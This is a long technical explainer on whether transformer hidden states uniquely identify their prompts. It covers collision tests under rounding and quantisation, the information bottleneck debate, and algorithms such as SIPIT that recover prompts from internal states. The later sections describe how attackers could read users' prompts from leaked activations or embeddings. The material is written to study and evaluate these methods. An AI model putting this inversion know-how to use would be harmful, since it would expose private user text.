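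Prompts that differ in their final token are relatively easy to separate, because their last-token states already differ before the first attention layer. The exhaustive test leaves out the harder case of prompts that end in the same token, such as "The cat sat" and "The dog sat", where attention has to carry the difference to the last position.

Another of their experiments does test this. They added the same ending, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. The next word is always "dog", and any differences between the states must come through attention. The closest two states in the last layer were 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B.

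But unrelated passages differ at almost every position, so attention has many differences to pick up. A harder test would change one early token in a long prompt and measure how much the state at the last token changes. None of these experiments does this systematically.

### Separation margins at 16 bits

The distance threshold of 0.000001 suits 32-bit numbers, but many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding could erase Llama's first-layer minimum distance of 0.001 if the entries were that large. Early layers tend to have smaller entries, where bfloat16 numbers are closer together, so the distance alone does not show whether rounding would make two states identical.

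von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested this directly. He ran Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion in bfloat16. The prompts came from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. He then checked whether any two last-token states were identical bit for bit, and found none at any layer.

The number of entries helps explain why rounding merges so few states. Suppose two states differ in every entry by 1% of a rounding step. Each entry then has about a 99% chance of rounding to the same value in both. If the entries round independently, the chance that all 4,096 do so is about 1 in 10¹⁸. Rounding therefore usually makes two states identical only when their entries differ by far less than one step.

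The strict minimum distance depends on a single pair of prompts, so von Strauss reports a less sensitive version of the separation margin. He measures the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour and takes the value that only 1% of these distances fall below. This margin grows with depth, as the minimum distances of Nikolaou and colleagues do, but the vectors also get longer. When von Strauss divides the margin by the average length of the vectors, it stays roughly the same from layer to layer. Greater length alone doesn't make the states easier to tell apart at a given precision, because doubling the length of every state doubles the distances between them but also roughly doubles the steps between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

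Under the theorem, training could bring states ever closer together. But when von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, the normalised margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout.

Von Strauss also varied prompt length from 16 to 512 tokens. The normalised margins again stayed fairly stable. A second measure, which divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, fell as the prompts got longer. He concludes that a given change of tokens moves the state less in longer prompts.

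This conclusion is weaker than it looks because he computed the measure on randomly chosen pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position. Going from 16 to 512 tokens multiplies the number of differing positions by about 32, so the measure would fall to about a thirty-second of its value even if the distance between the states stayed the same. His result does not show what happens when someone changes one token in a long prompt.

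The longest prompts in this comparison are also well short of the 3,862 tokens at which collisions become certain. Testing prompts beyond that length would probably not reveal any collisions, since a sample of 100,000 is far too small to contain a colliding pair by chance.

### Rounding the states and rounding the weights

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Rounding the hidden states and rounding the model's weights affect collisions differently.

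von Strauss rounded the states. He first ran the model in bfloat16 and stored its last-token states. For each layer he then found the largest absolute value R of any entry and rounded all entries to an evenly spaced grid between −R and R. With b bits, the step between grid points is

δ = 2R / (2^b − 1)

which is less than 1% of R at 8 bits and about 13% of R at 4 bits. At 8 bits he found no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

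The grid probably causes these collisions. A single unusually large entry sets R for the whole layer, and every entry smaller than R/15 then becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that clipping extreme values or giving each entry its own scale could reduce the distortion. A shortage of storable states cannot explain the collisions, because 4 bits per entry still allow 2^16,384 states and there are at most 100,000 prompts.

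He also derives a condition under which rounding is safe. Rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector of d entries by at most √d × δ/2. Two states at least a distance m apart remain distinct if each moves by less than m/2, which gives

δ < m / √d

For a state with 4,096 entries, the step must be smaller than m/64, where m is the margin. At 8 bits, this holds if R is less than about 2m. At 4 bits, it holds only if R is less than about m/8. Von Strauss reports that the Llama model's layers are consistent with the 8-bit condition, but that the deeper layers, where the collisions appear, fail the 4-bit condition.

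The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer can fail it and still have no collisions. It also requires the true minimum distance, but the margin he plots leaves out the closest 1% of prompts, which are the most likely to collide.

Weight quantisation rounds a model's parameters, but the model can still store its states at 16 bits or more. This makes it a slightly different model with as many storable states as before. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, found no collisions, and wrote that quantisation "more than doubles the minimum distance between representations". Their figures for the last layer support this in four of six cases.

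| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 (5.2 times) | 2.281 (1.8 times) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 (2.4 times) | 1.748 (1.5 times) |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 (2.4 times) | 18.368 (2.1 times) |

At 8 bits the distance more than doubles in all three models, but at 4 bits it does so only in Phi-4-mini. An increase in distance does not show that quantised models keep prompts apart better, because raw distances would also grow if quantisation made the vectors longer. In every model, 8-bit rounding increases the distance more than 4-bit rounding does, which is odd because it changes the weights less. The safer conclusion is that weight quantisation caused no collisions among the sampled prompts. It also caused none in two larger models with 4-bit weights, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 70 billion.

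### Sequences built to be hard to separate

A random sample of natural text contains few of the pairs that are hardest to separate. Barbero and colleagues constructed such pairs for their convergence theorem by repeating a sequence's final token once. The closest pairs in the natural sample, code with and without extra newlines at the end, are very similar to these constructed pairs.

Apart from any change in the position vector, the extra token can affect the last-token state only through attention, which computes a weighted average. Suppose a layer attends equally to all positions and represents the digits 0 and 1 by the numbers 0 and 1. For a sequence of 256 digits, half of them ones, the average is 0.5. Adding another 1 at the end raises the average to 129/257, or about 0.50195. The next bfloat16 number after 0.5 is about 0.50391, so both averages round to 0.5. A real state has thousands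 of entries, and all of them must round to the same values for the two states to match, so the difference must be smaller and the sequence longer.

Barbero and colleagues show why the theorem needs the influence of position to fade with distance by comparing two alternating patterns of attention scores, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The resulting attention weights differ by a total of about 0.92, out of a possible 2, however long the patterns are. A suitable position signal could therefore prevent the states from converging.

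They measured the last-layer states of a trained model, Gemma 7B, which Google released with public weights. They asked it to count the ones in a string of ones, then compared its state with the state for a string with one more. At a length of around 50, the difference between the states was close to the smallest that the number format can represent. The difference shrank more slowly when the strings were random digits followed by one or two ones. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit of a long string of ones kept the states well apart. These measurements show how close the states come, but not how many pairs are identical bit for bit.

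The results are consistent with those of Nikolaou and colleagues, because a sample of 100,000 natural prompts would hardly ever contain two strings of about 50 ones that differ by a single digit. But such pairs can arise in practice, since people sometimes ask models to count or copy repeated symbols.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, on tasks of this kind. When they asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" when the string reached a length of about 300. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit, and better when zeros and ones alternated. In counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with length, and "100" was by far its most common answer, which suggests it was guessing a familiar number.

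Barbero and colleagues attribute the first digit's advantage to over-squashing, in which a network compresses information from many inputs into a vector of fixed size. Information can travel to the last position by many routes. In a model with two layers and five tokens, the first token has five routes, because its information can pass through any of the five positions after the first layer, while the last token has only one. They prove an upper limit on how strongly the final state responds to each input token, given by a sum over these routes, weighted by attention. Earlier tokens therefore have more chances to influence the final state. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) also connects over-squashing to the convergence of states, which it describes as affecting the last token disproportionately.

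If two strings with different numbers of ones produce states that the model cannot distinguish, it must give the same answer for both, so at least one answer is wrong. But a model can also have a different state for each string and still answer "100" every time because it never learned to count. Barbero and colleagues measured the states in Gemma and the errors in Gemini, so their experiments do not show that converging states caused those errors.

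One of their results suggests that some of the errors had another cause. Gemini did much better at finding the final zero when the prompt included a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 and that the model should check carefully. The hint did not reveal the answer, so information about the zero must still have been available at some position in the prompt. The state matrix still contained the digit, but without the hint the model did not bring it into the state that produced the answer.

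## Can a state that identifies its input still be compressed?

Lossless compression shortens a file but allows exact recovery, while lossy compression, as in an MP3, discards detail that most listeners would not miss. Researchers who describe neural networks as compressing their inputs usually mean the lossy kind, in which the network keeps what helps with its task and drops the rest. Training can produce a similar effect in an injective network by moving some states so close together that a reader with limited precision cannot tell them apart, even though every state remains distinct and still identifies its prompt.

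### Two bits exactly, one bit at a tolerance

Suppose training moves the states of the four-prompt toy model from evenly spaced positions into two tight pairs.

| Prompt | Early state | Early, to the nearest half | Late state | Late, to the nearest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat sleeps" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Le chat dort" | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "The soup boils" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "La soupe bout" | 3 | 3 | 1.01 | 1 |

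The mutual information between the prompt X and the state T is H(T) − H(T|X). The prompt fully determines the state, so H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information equals H(T). With four equally likely prompts and four distinct states, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits both early and late. For a reader who rounds each state to the nearest half, the mutual information falls from 2 bits to 1, and the remaining bit identifies the subject of the sentence but not its language.

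Noise has much the same effect as rounding. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the late states leaves about 1.002 bits of information about the input, while a standard deviation of 0.001 leaves almost exactly 2 bits. The same states can therefore be lossless at perfect resolution and compressed at a coarser one.

### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers had argued over this distinction years before the injectivity theorem. The information bottleneck is a theory of what makes a good internal representation T of an input X. T should contain as much information as possible about a target Y and as little as possible about everything else in X. Formally, it should minimise

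I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where a larger β puts more weight on information about the target. Suppose the target in the toy model is the subject, the reader rounds to the nearest half, and β is 2. The expression is then 2 − 2 = 0 for the early states and 1 − 2 = −1 for the late ones, so the late states are better.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that ordinary training moves networks towards such representations. They trained small networks whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, using the activation function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, so each input contained 12 bits of information. The yes-or-no target label depended only on which of 64 groups the pattern belonged to, so a layer could discard at least half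 of the 12 bits without losing any information about the label.

To measure the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

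Several groups replied that the mutual information could not have fallen. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, noted that these networks are deterministic, so I(X;T) = H(T), as in the toy model. They added that with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, the map from a finite set of inputs to a layer is injective except for a set of weights of measure zero. This is the same kind of claim that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers seven years later. It implies that

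I(X;T) = H(T) = H(X) = 12 bits

in every layer and throughout training. Even a layer of two units can hold all 12 bits, because a real number can have any number of digits. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the 2017 measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached this constant.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* when they asked whether one could train a network by minimising the bottleneck expression directly. With finitely many inputs, the expression changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing the same representation. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. With continuous inputs and an activation function like tanh, I(X;T) is infinite for almost all weights. They also cite an experiment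 by Saxe and colleagues (2018) in which I(X;T) stayed at the logarithm of the number of data points throughout training.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had written that mutual information needs some noise to be useful, since without it the measure cannot distinguish simple functions from complex ones. But they used bins only to measure the network, and each layer still received the previous layer's unrounded outputs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes noise inside a network from noise or binning used only to measure it. The 2017 curves showed how well inputs could be told apart using 30 bins per unit, and the unrounded outputs passed to the next layer may have allowed finer distinctions.

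### What the bins were measuring

Goldfeld and colleagues then put the noise inside the network by adding a small random number to each hidden unit's output. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 51 errors when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 50 without noise. At 0.5, it made about 2,200. Networks with a little noise are therefore a reasonable stand-in for ordinary ones. Their mutual information can rise and fall.

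Their simplest example is a single unit that computes tanh(*wx* + *b*). The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. During training, *w* grows from 0 and *b* settles at about −2.3*w*. The table shows the unit's outputs before noise for four illustrative values of *w*, with *b* set to −2.3*w*.

| *w* | Output for −3 | Output for −1 | Output for 1 | Output for 3 | Exact information | Information with noise of 0.01 |
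|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | −0.79 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0.14 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | −0.99995 | −0.997 | −0.86 | 0.60 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | about −1 | about −1 | −0.999995 | 0.998 | 2 bits | 0.8 bits |

In exact arithmetic, distinct inputs merge only when *w* = 0. With noise, the information rises, then falls in two stages as first two and then three inputs of the same class become indistinguishable. The remaining 0.8 bits are the information in the class label.

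The last row also shows that rounding can turn clustering into a collision. At *w* = 5, the outputs for −3 and −1 differ by about 10⁻¹⁴, and a 32-bit number format rounds both to −1. Training has then destroyed information in the stored network, although the exact function is still injective.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the 2017 network. Information in the fifth layer began to fall after about 80 passes through the data, as the states gathered into clusters of inputs mostly from the same class. When they constrained the weights to keep units away from the ends of the tanh range, the clusters and the compression almost disappeared. The constrained network classified 98% of new inputs correctly, compared with 97% for the unconstrained one. The unconstrained network's test loss worsened late in training while two of its layers were still compressing.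 This comparison covers one small problem, but it shows that a network can generalise well without this kind of compression.

Binning each unit separately stops being informative in wider layers. In the digit classifier, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit and still found that nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own combination of bins. A layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ such combinations, far more than there are images. The distances between states still showed clear clustering by class. A language model's states have thousands of entries, so detecting compression in them requires a different measure.

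### Language-model training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use such a measure to argue that language-model training is a form of lossy compression. They estimate the information between tokens and hidden states in five steps:

1. They scale every hidden state to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. They draw 100 random directions and compute the cosine of the angle between the state and each of them.
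3. A softmax turns the 100 cosines into weights that sum to one.
4. They average these weights over all the states in a layer and compute the entropy of the average, divided by log 100 so that the maximum is 1.
5. They repeat step 4 using only the states at one particular token, such as "cat", do the same for every other token, and average the results by how often each token occurs.

The estimate of I(X;Z), where Z is the states, is the result of step 4 minus that of step 5, averaged over layers. Grouping the states by the next token instead gives I(Y;Z). Conklin and colleagues also group them by sequences of two, three and four tokens. They stop at four because most longer contexts occur only once in the data.

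They applied this to 10,000 web texts and to saved versions of OLMo2, a family of open models, from different points in training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following token rose first. Then, as the model's prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token started to fall, and it kept falling for most of the remaining training while information about the following token held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model also gained information about the following token at first but then failed to compress, and Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

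These findings do not contradict injectivity. If each state identifies the text up to its position, it also identifies the current token, so the exact information about that token stays constant throughout training. The estimate is a coarser measure of how differently the states of different tokens are spread over the 100 directions. It is zero when every token has the same average weights, even if no two states coincide. A similar comparison in the late toy model would find no information about language, because the English states (0 and 1) and the French states (0.01 and 1.01) round to the same two values. Conklin and colleagues say they do not estimate the entropy of a model's true distribution of states, only a quantity useful for comparing models on the same data. Their results therefore support calling the states "lossy" at this resolution.

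The coarse measure correlates with benchmark performance. Across 47 open models, Conklin and colleagues compared results on six benchmarks with the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which is 1 for a model they count as optimally compressed. The rank correlation was 0.52. The correlation between performance and information about the current token alone was −0.38, so models with less of this information tended to do better. The ratio did not predict how well a model followed precise instructions (correlation 0.07). Many of the models come from the same few families, and these correlations do not show that compression causes good performance.

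The ratio is also harder to interpret for longer sequences. Many four-token sequences occur only once in the sample, so step 5 often has only one state to use, whether the sequence comes before or after it. This pushes the two estimates towards the same value, and so their ratio towards 1, regardless of what the model has learned. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their four-token estimates are noisy because they have too little data. The single-token results are better evidence because most tokens recur often.

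### Reading a state through its neighbours

A single number for mutual information does not tell us which details have become hard to distinguish. *InversionView* (2024) presents a method for finding out. It starts from the observation that, in realistic networks, different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation (an internal value or vector such as a hidden state). It therefore collects all inputs whose activations are close to the one under study. For an activation z and a threshold ε, this set is the ε-preimage:

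{x : the distance between f(x) and z is at most ε}

where f(x) is the activation that input x produces. Whatever the inputs in the set have in common is the information that z contains at that tolerance. For the late toy state 0, the sets are:

| Threshold ε | Inputs in the set | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | "The cat sleeps" | The exact sentence |
| 0.1 | "The cat sleeps", "Le chat dort" | The subject, but not the language |
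| 2 | All four | Neither subject nor language |

Nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt to build such a list. *InversionView* instead trains a second model, a decoder, on stored pairs of activations and inputs. Given an activation, the decoder generates inputs that are likely to produce a similar one. A researcher can check each input by running the original model on it and measuring how far the resulting activation is from the given one. But this check does not find inputs that the decoder failed to generate. For example, a decoder trained mostly on English text might generate only English sentences for an activation that some French sentences also nearly reproduce. The activation would then wrongly appear to encode which language the input is in.

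When ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest other state, injectivity guarantees that the list contains only one prompt. As ε grows, other prompts join the list, and their order shows which differences the model represents weakly. No value of ε is right for every purpose, but one reasonable choice is the smallest change in the state that noticeably alters the model's output. A researcher would have to measure this by intervening on the state.

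### Do models discard what prediction does not need?

The "lazy dog" prompts of Nikolaou and colleagues are different passages followed by the same unfinished sentence, so they all call for the same next word. The smallest distance between the last-token states of any two of these prompts was well above the collision threshold at every depth reported. On the bottleneck view, those states should be nearly the same.

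| Layer | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Middle | 2.302 | 0.733 | 0.265 |
| Last | 18.913 | 6.227 | 3.494 |

They also built prompts that give a few worked translations or additions and then ask for one more. The prompts differed only in the separator before each answer, such as an arrow or a colon, so the correct answer was the same. Among about 140,000 pairs, the closest last-layer states in Mistral-7B were 2.3 apart for translation and 4.4 apart for addition. This test is easier than the first because the prompts end in different tokens.

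These results rule out exact merging in the samples, but not compression. Detecting compression would require comparing the distances between prompts that share a next token with the distances between prompts that do not. Nikolaou and colleagues report only the smallest distance in each set. The increase in distance with depth is not evidence against compression either, because the vectors also get longer in later layers.

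The passage before the "lazy dog" sentence may also matter for prediction. It can affect the probabilities of less likely next words, and it certainly affects what should come after "dog". Later positions can use attention to read this position's states in earlier layers, so training can favour keeping information in those states that isn't needed to predict the next word.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue more generally that their theorem challenges accounts that describe learning as compression through a bottleneck. In GPT-2 Small, they extended each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different next tokens. From the first layer to the last, the smallest distance between the resulting states rose on average from 1.85 to 4.64, while the states' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, fell from about 21 to 16. The researchers interpret this as evidence that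 the network preserves its input while arranging it in an increasingly structured way.

The theorem rules out the claim that exact information about the input falls during training, but it is compatible with clustering, which Goldfeld and colleagues observed in networks they also described as injective. The GPT-2 measurements compare the layers of one trained model, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed each layer through training, so the measurements do not directly test the 2017 claim.

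A better test would use artificial data to construct prompts that give the same probabilities for everything that follows. Suppose a source produces the symbols A and B and repeats its previous symbol 90% of the time. The histories AAB and BAB then give the same probabilities for all later symbols, because only the last symbol matters. If A and B are equally likely at the start, a history of ten symbols contains about 5.2 bits, of which prediction requires only one. An ideal bottleneck would therefore give all 512 ten-symbol histories that end in B the same state, whereas a transformer that meets the theorem's assumptions almost surely gives each of them a different state.

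For more complicated sources, the last symbol is not enough to predict the future, because the source may switch between modes that an observer cannot see directly. The observer can at best assign a probability to each mode given the history so far. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and histories with the same belief state give the same probabilities for future symbols.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports experiments with transformers trained on such data. One source, called Mess3, has three modes, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states together form a fractal. The researchers recorded the hidden states at all positions, searched for a linear projection onto a plane that would reproduce this fractal, and found one that closely resembled it. The resemblance was closer when prediction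 loss was lower.

A linear map can therefore recover the belief state from the hidden states. If the match were perfect, histories with the same distribution over futures would land on the same point in the plane. But they could still differ in the directions of the hidden state that the projection ignores, so the result is compatible with both strong compression and a state that also keeps plenty of detail about the past.

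Comparing distances between full hidden states would help to decide between these possibilities. Goldfeld and colleagues did this for images of digits and found that, after one pass through the training data, the later layers already placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. For language models, one could test whether histories that share a future have closer states than histories that do not. There is little reason to expect the distances between states with a shared future to reach zero, because removing a difference that has no effect on the model's predictions does not lower the loss.

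## How is a prompt recovered from internal states?

If a trained model's hidden states differ from prompt to prompt, anyone who obtains the states can use those differences to work out the prompt. They can guess what it contains, run the model on the guess and compare the resulting states with the ones they have. SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via ITerative updates), the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, guesses one token at a time. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it needs at most about a million guesses. Guessing whole prompts would be infeasible, because there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

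### One token at a time

SIPIT requires the state matrix at some layer, with one row for every position, and the model's weights up to that layer. Because attention is causal, it can work from left to right. At each position it does the following:

1. It takes the tokens recovered so far as a prefix, which is empty at the start.
2. It appends a candidate token and runs the model up to the chosen layer.
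3. It compares the resulting state at the new position with the observed one.
4. If they match, it keeps the token and moves to the next position. If not, it tries another token.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, where "cat" is 1, "dog" is 2 and "sat" is 3. The state at each position is the token's own number plus half the sum of the earlier tokens' numbers. Someone observes the states 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

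| Position | Known prefix | Observed state | State if "cat" | State if "dog" | State if "sat" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | "cat" |
| 2 | "cat" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | "dog" |
| 3 | "cat dog" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | "cat" |

The prompt was "cat dog cat". The state 2.5 means "dog" at the second position and "cat" at the third, so it identifies a token only when the prefix is known.

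For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary V, SIPIT needs at most T × |V| tests. This comes to nine tests in the toy model and about a million (20 × 50,257) for a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 Small. Nikolaou and colleagues describe this as linear time, but the bound is on the number of tests, not the running time. Each test runs the model with attention over the whole prefix, so tests late in a long prompt take longer.

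### Choosing which token to try next

In random order, the search would go through about half the vocabulary at each position before finding the right token. SIPIT uses a gradient to find it sooner. The model's layers accept any vector in place of a token's embedding, so the algorithm puts an adjustable vector e at the unknown position and computes

½‖F(e) − ĥ‖²

where F(e) is the state that e produces after the known prefix and ĥ is the observed state. A gradient step changes e to reduce this error. SIPIT then tries the token whose embedding is nearest to e. If that token fails, SIPIT rules it out and takes another step.

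At the second position in the toy model, F(e) is e + 0.5 and the gradient is e − 2. If the search starts at e = 3 with a step size of 0.8, one step moves e to 2.2. The nearest token is then "dog", which is correct.

The gradient affects only the order in which SIPIT tries tokens. SIPIT never tries the same token twice at a position, so it must eventually reach the right one, even if the gradient points in the wrong direction.

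### How much error the search tolerates

In practice, a recomputed state rarely equals the observed one exactly. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that the result of adding floating-point numbers depends on the order of addition, and a graphics processor running many operations in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Differences in hardware and software settings also cause variation. The search therefore has to accept any candidate whose state is within some tolerance ε of the observed one.

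The largest safe tolerance depends on how far apart the candidates are. For a given prefix, let F(v) be the state that token v produces. The local separation margin is

Δ = the smallest ‖F(v) − F(v′)‖ over all pairs of different tokens v and v′

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their injectivity theorem, SIPIT almost surely recovers the exact prompt if at every position

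error ≤ ε < Δ/2

In the toy model Δ is 1, so any error below 0.5 is harmless. An error of 0.6 at the second position would turn 2.5 into 3.1, which is closer to the state for "sat" (3.5) than to the state for "dog" (2.5). A wrong token like this can be detected at the next position. With the wrong prefix "cat sat", the candidates at the third position would produce 3, 4 and 5, and none is within the safe tolerance of the observed 2.5.

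Computing Δ would require running every token in the vocabulary at every position, which the gradient is meant to avoid. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest either starting with a small tolerance and raising it only when no token matches, or setting it from the states of known prompts.

### Results on GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

SIPIT recovered every token in each of the following experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues.

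| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100, of which 10% random tokens | 20 | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 50 from its training data | 100 | 146 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 50 from Wikipedia | 100 | 129 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 50 of random tokens | 100 | 107 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 549 seconds |

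On the 20-token prompts, the same search with candidates in random order also recovered every prompt, but it took about 3,890 seconds per prompt, 139 times as long. A third method, HardPrompts, took about 6,130 seconds and recovered none of them. The comparison with HardPrompts is weak because it was designed for models that combine images and text, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to replace its objective to use it here.

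The time per token was about the same for prompts of 20 and 100 tokens, as expected if total time grows linearly with prompt length. The choice of layer also made little difference. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery from the last layer took only slightly longer than from the first.

SIPIT also recovered the random sequences, so it doesn't depend on the text being predictable. It recovered them fastest, although times varied widely within each group. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that natural sentences take longer because their states lie in tighter clusters, which makes the gradient less informative.

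In the 4-bit runs, SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama. The number of guesses grew in proportion to vocabulary size, at least across these two models. Nikolaou and colleagues also present these runs as evidence that the search tolerates noise from quantisation. The runs support this only if the states came from the 4-bit model and the search used more precise weights. If both used the same 4-bit weights, the observed and recomputed states would contain the same rounding, leaving no extra noise to tolerate.

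### Other searches over the full state matrix

In May 2025, five months before SIPIT, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues published the same position-by-position search in *Hidden No More*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They wanted to test privacy schemes in which an outside company runs the model on hidden states in scrambled order and supposedly cannot read the prompt. They call the attack conceptually simple but say that, to their knowledge, nobody had described it before.

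Instead of a gradient, they use a language model to rank the candidates by how likely each is to come next. This cuts the average number of tests to about 100 per position and the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes. They tested the search on 1,000 web texts, each cut to at most 50 tokens, using six layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered every prompt exactly from all six Gemma layers and four of the Llama layers. The other two Llama layers gave 99.9% and 99.7%.

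The search failed in a few cases because the tolerance was too large, mostly around newlines, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The language model ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the search accepted the wrong token because it produced a state close enough to the observed one. The right token usually had a smaller error, so testing the whole vocabulary and taking the best match would usually have avoided the mistake, but it would have taken much more computation.

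The algorithm in the May 2025 paper stops at the first candidate within the tolerance, as SIPIT does, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that this earlier method has to score every token before it commits to one. The two methods differ in how they order candidates and in the proof of correctness.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also use a gradient, but at each position they finish the continuous search before testing any tokens. They adjust the vector e for up to K steps, then test the C tokens nearest to e, starting with the nearest, and keep the first whose state matches. If none matches, they keep the nearest token.

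On 10-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, with K = 600 and C = 100, this method recovered 35% of 100 web texts exactly, but only 10% of 100 Wikipedia passages. With K = 1,000 and C = 2,000, it recovered 66.9% of 450 web texts, and with K = 2,000 and C = 10,000, 97.5% of 200. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that most errors were near misses that a wider choice of candidates can correct. But 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the most accurate version is closer to an exhaustive search, which the theory already guarantees will work.

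They also ran the released SIPIT code on the same 100 prompts as their own method. SIPIT recovered all of the prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while their method recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token, or 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

The advantage of the slower method is that it records the search in detail. After choosing each token, it measures how far that token's state is from the observed one and adds up these errors along the prompt. For correctly recovered prompts, the total stays around 10⁻¹¹, while a wrong token raises it by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the prompt. An attacker can therefore tell whether the recovery succeeded without seeing the original text. SIPIT offers a similar check, since it accepts a token only when the states match.

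Most of the errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. Słowikowski and Majewski infer that names, numbers and technical terms are the easiest to recover. Part of their evidence is that 417 of the 542 failures were tokens beginning with a space. But most words in English text follow a space, so these tokens would account for most failures even if every kind of token were equally hard to recover. Failure rates for each kind of token would be better evidence.

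### Trained inverters

People outside a company usually cannot see its model's weights or full state matrix, but they may have a single vector that represents a whole text, or the probabilities of the next token. To turn these outputs back into text, researchers train a second model, called an inverter, on many pairs of texts and their outputs.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, a method for recovering text from embeddings, the single vectors that search systems use to compare passages. Vec2Text drafts a text, compares the draft's embedding with the target, revises the draft, and repeats. In *Language Model Inversion*, also from 2023, Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained an inverter to recover the prompt from a list of next-token probabilities.

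Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues extended the second approach in 2025, in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Their inverter uses next-token probabilities from a sequence of generation steps instead of one. It first compresses each step's list of probabilities to the length of a hidden state. This loses almost no information, because the unembedding matrix computes all the token scores from the last token's hidden state. In Mistral-7B, the 4,096 numbers in that state determine all 32,000 scores. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, this inverter recovers more prompts exactly than the earlier one, but does not guarantee exact recovery.

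| Method | Works from | Also needs | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | States at every position | Model weights | All prompts in the reported tests, with a proof |
| Thomas and colleagues | States at every position | Model weights and a language model to rank candidates | 99.7% to 100% of prompts, depending on layer |
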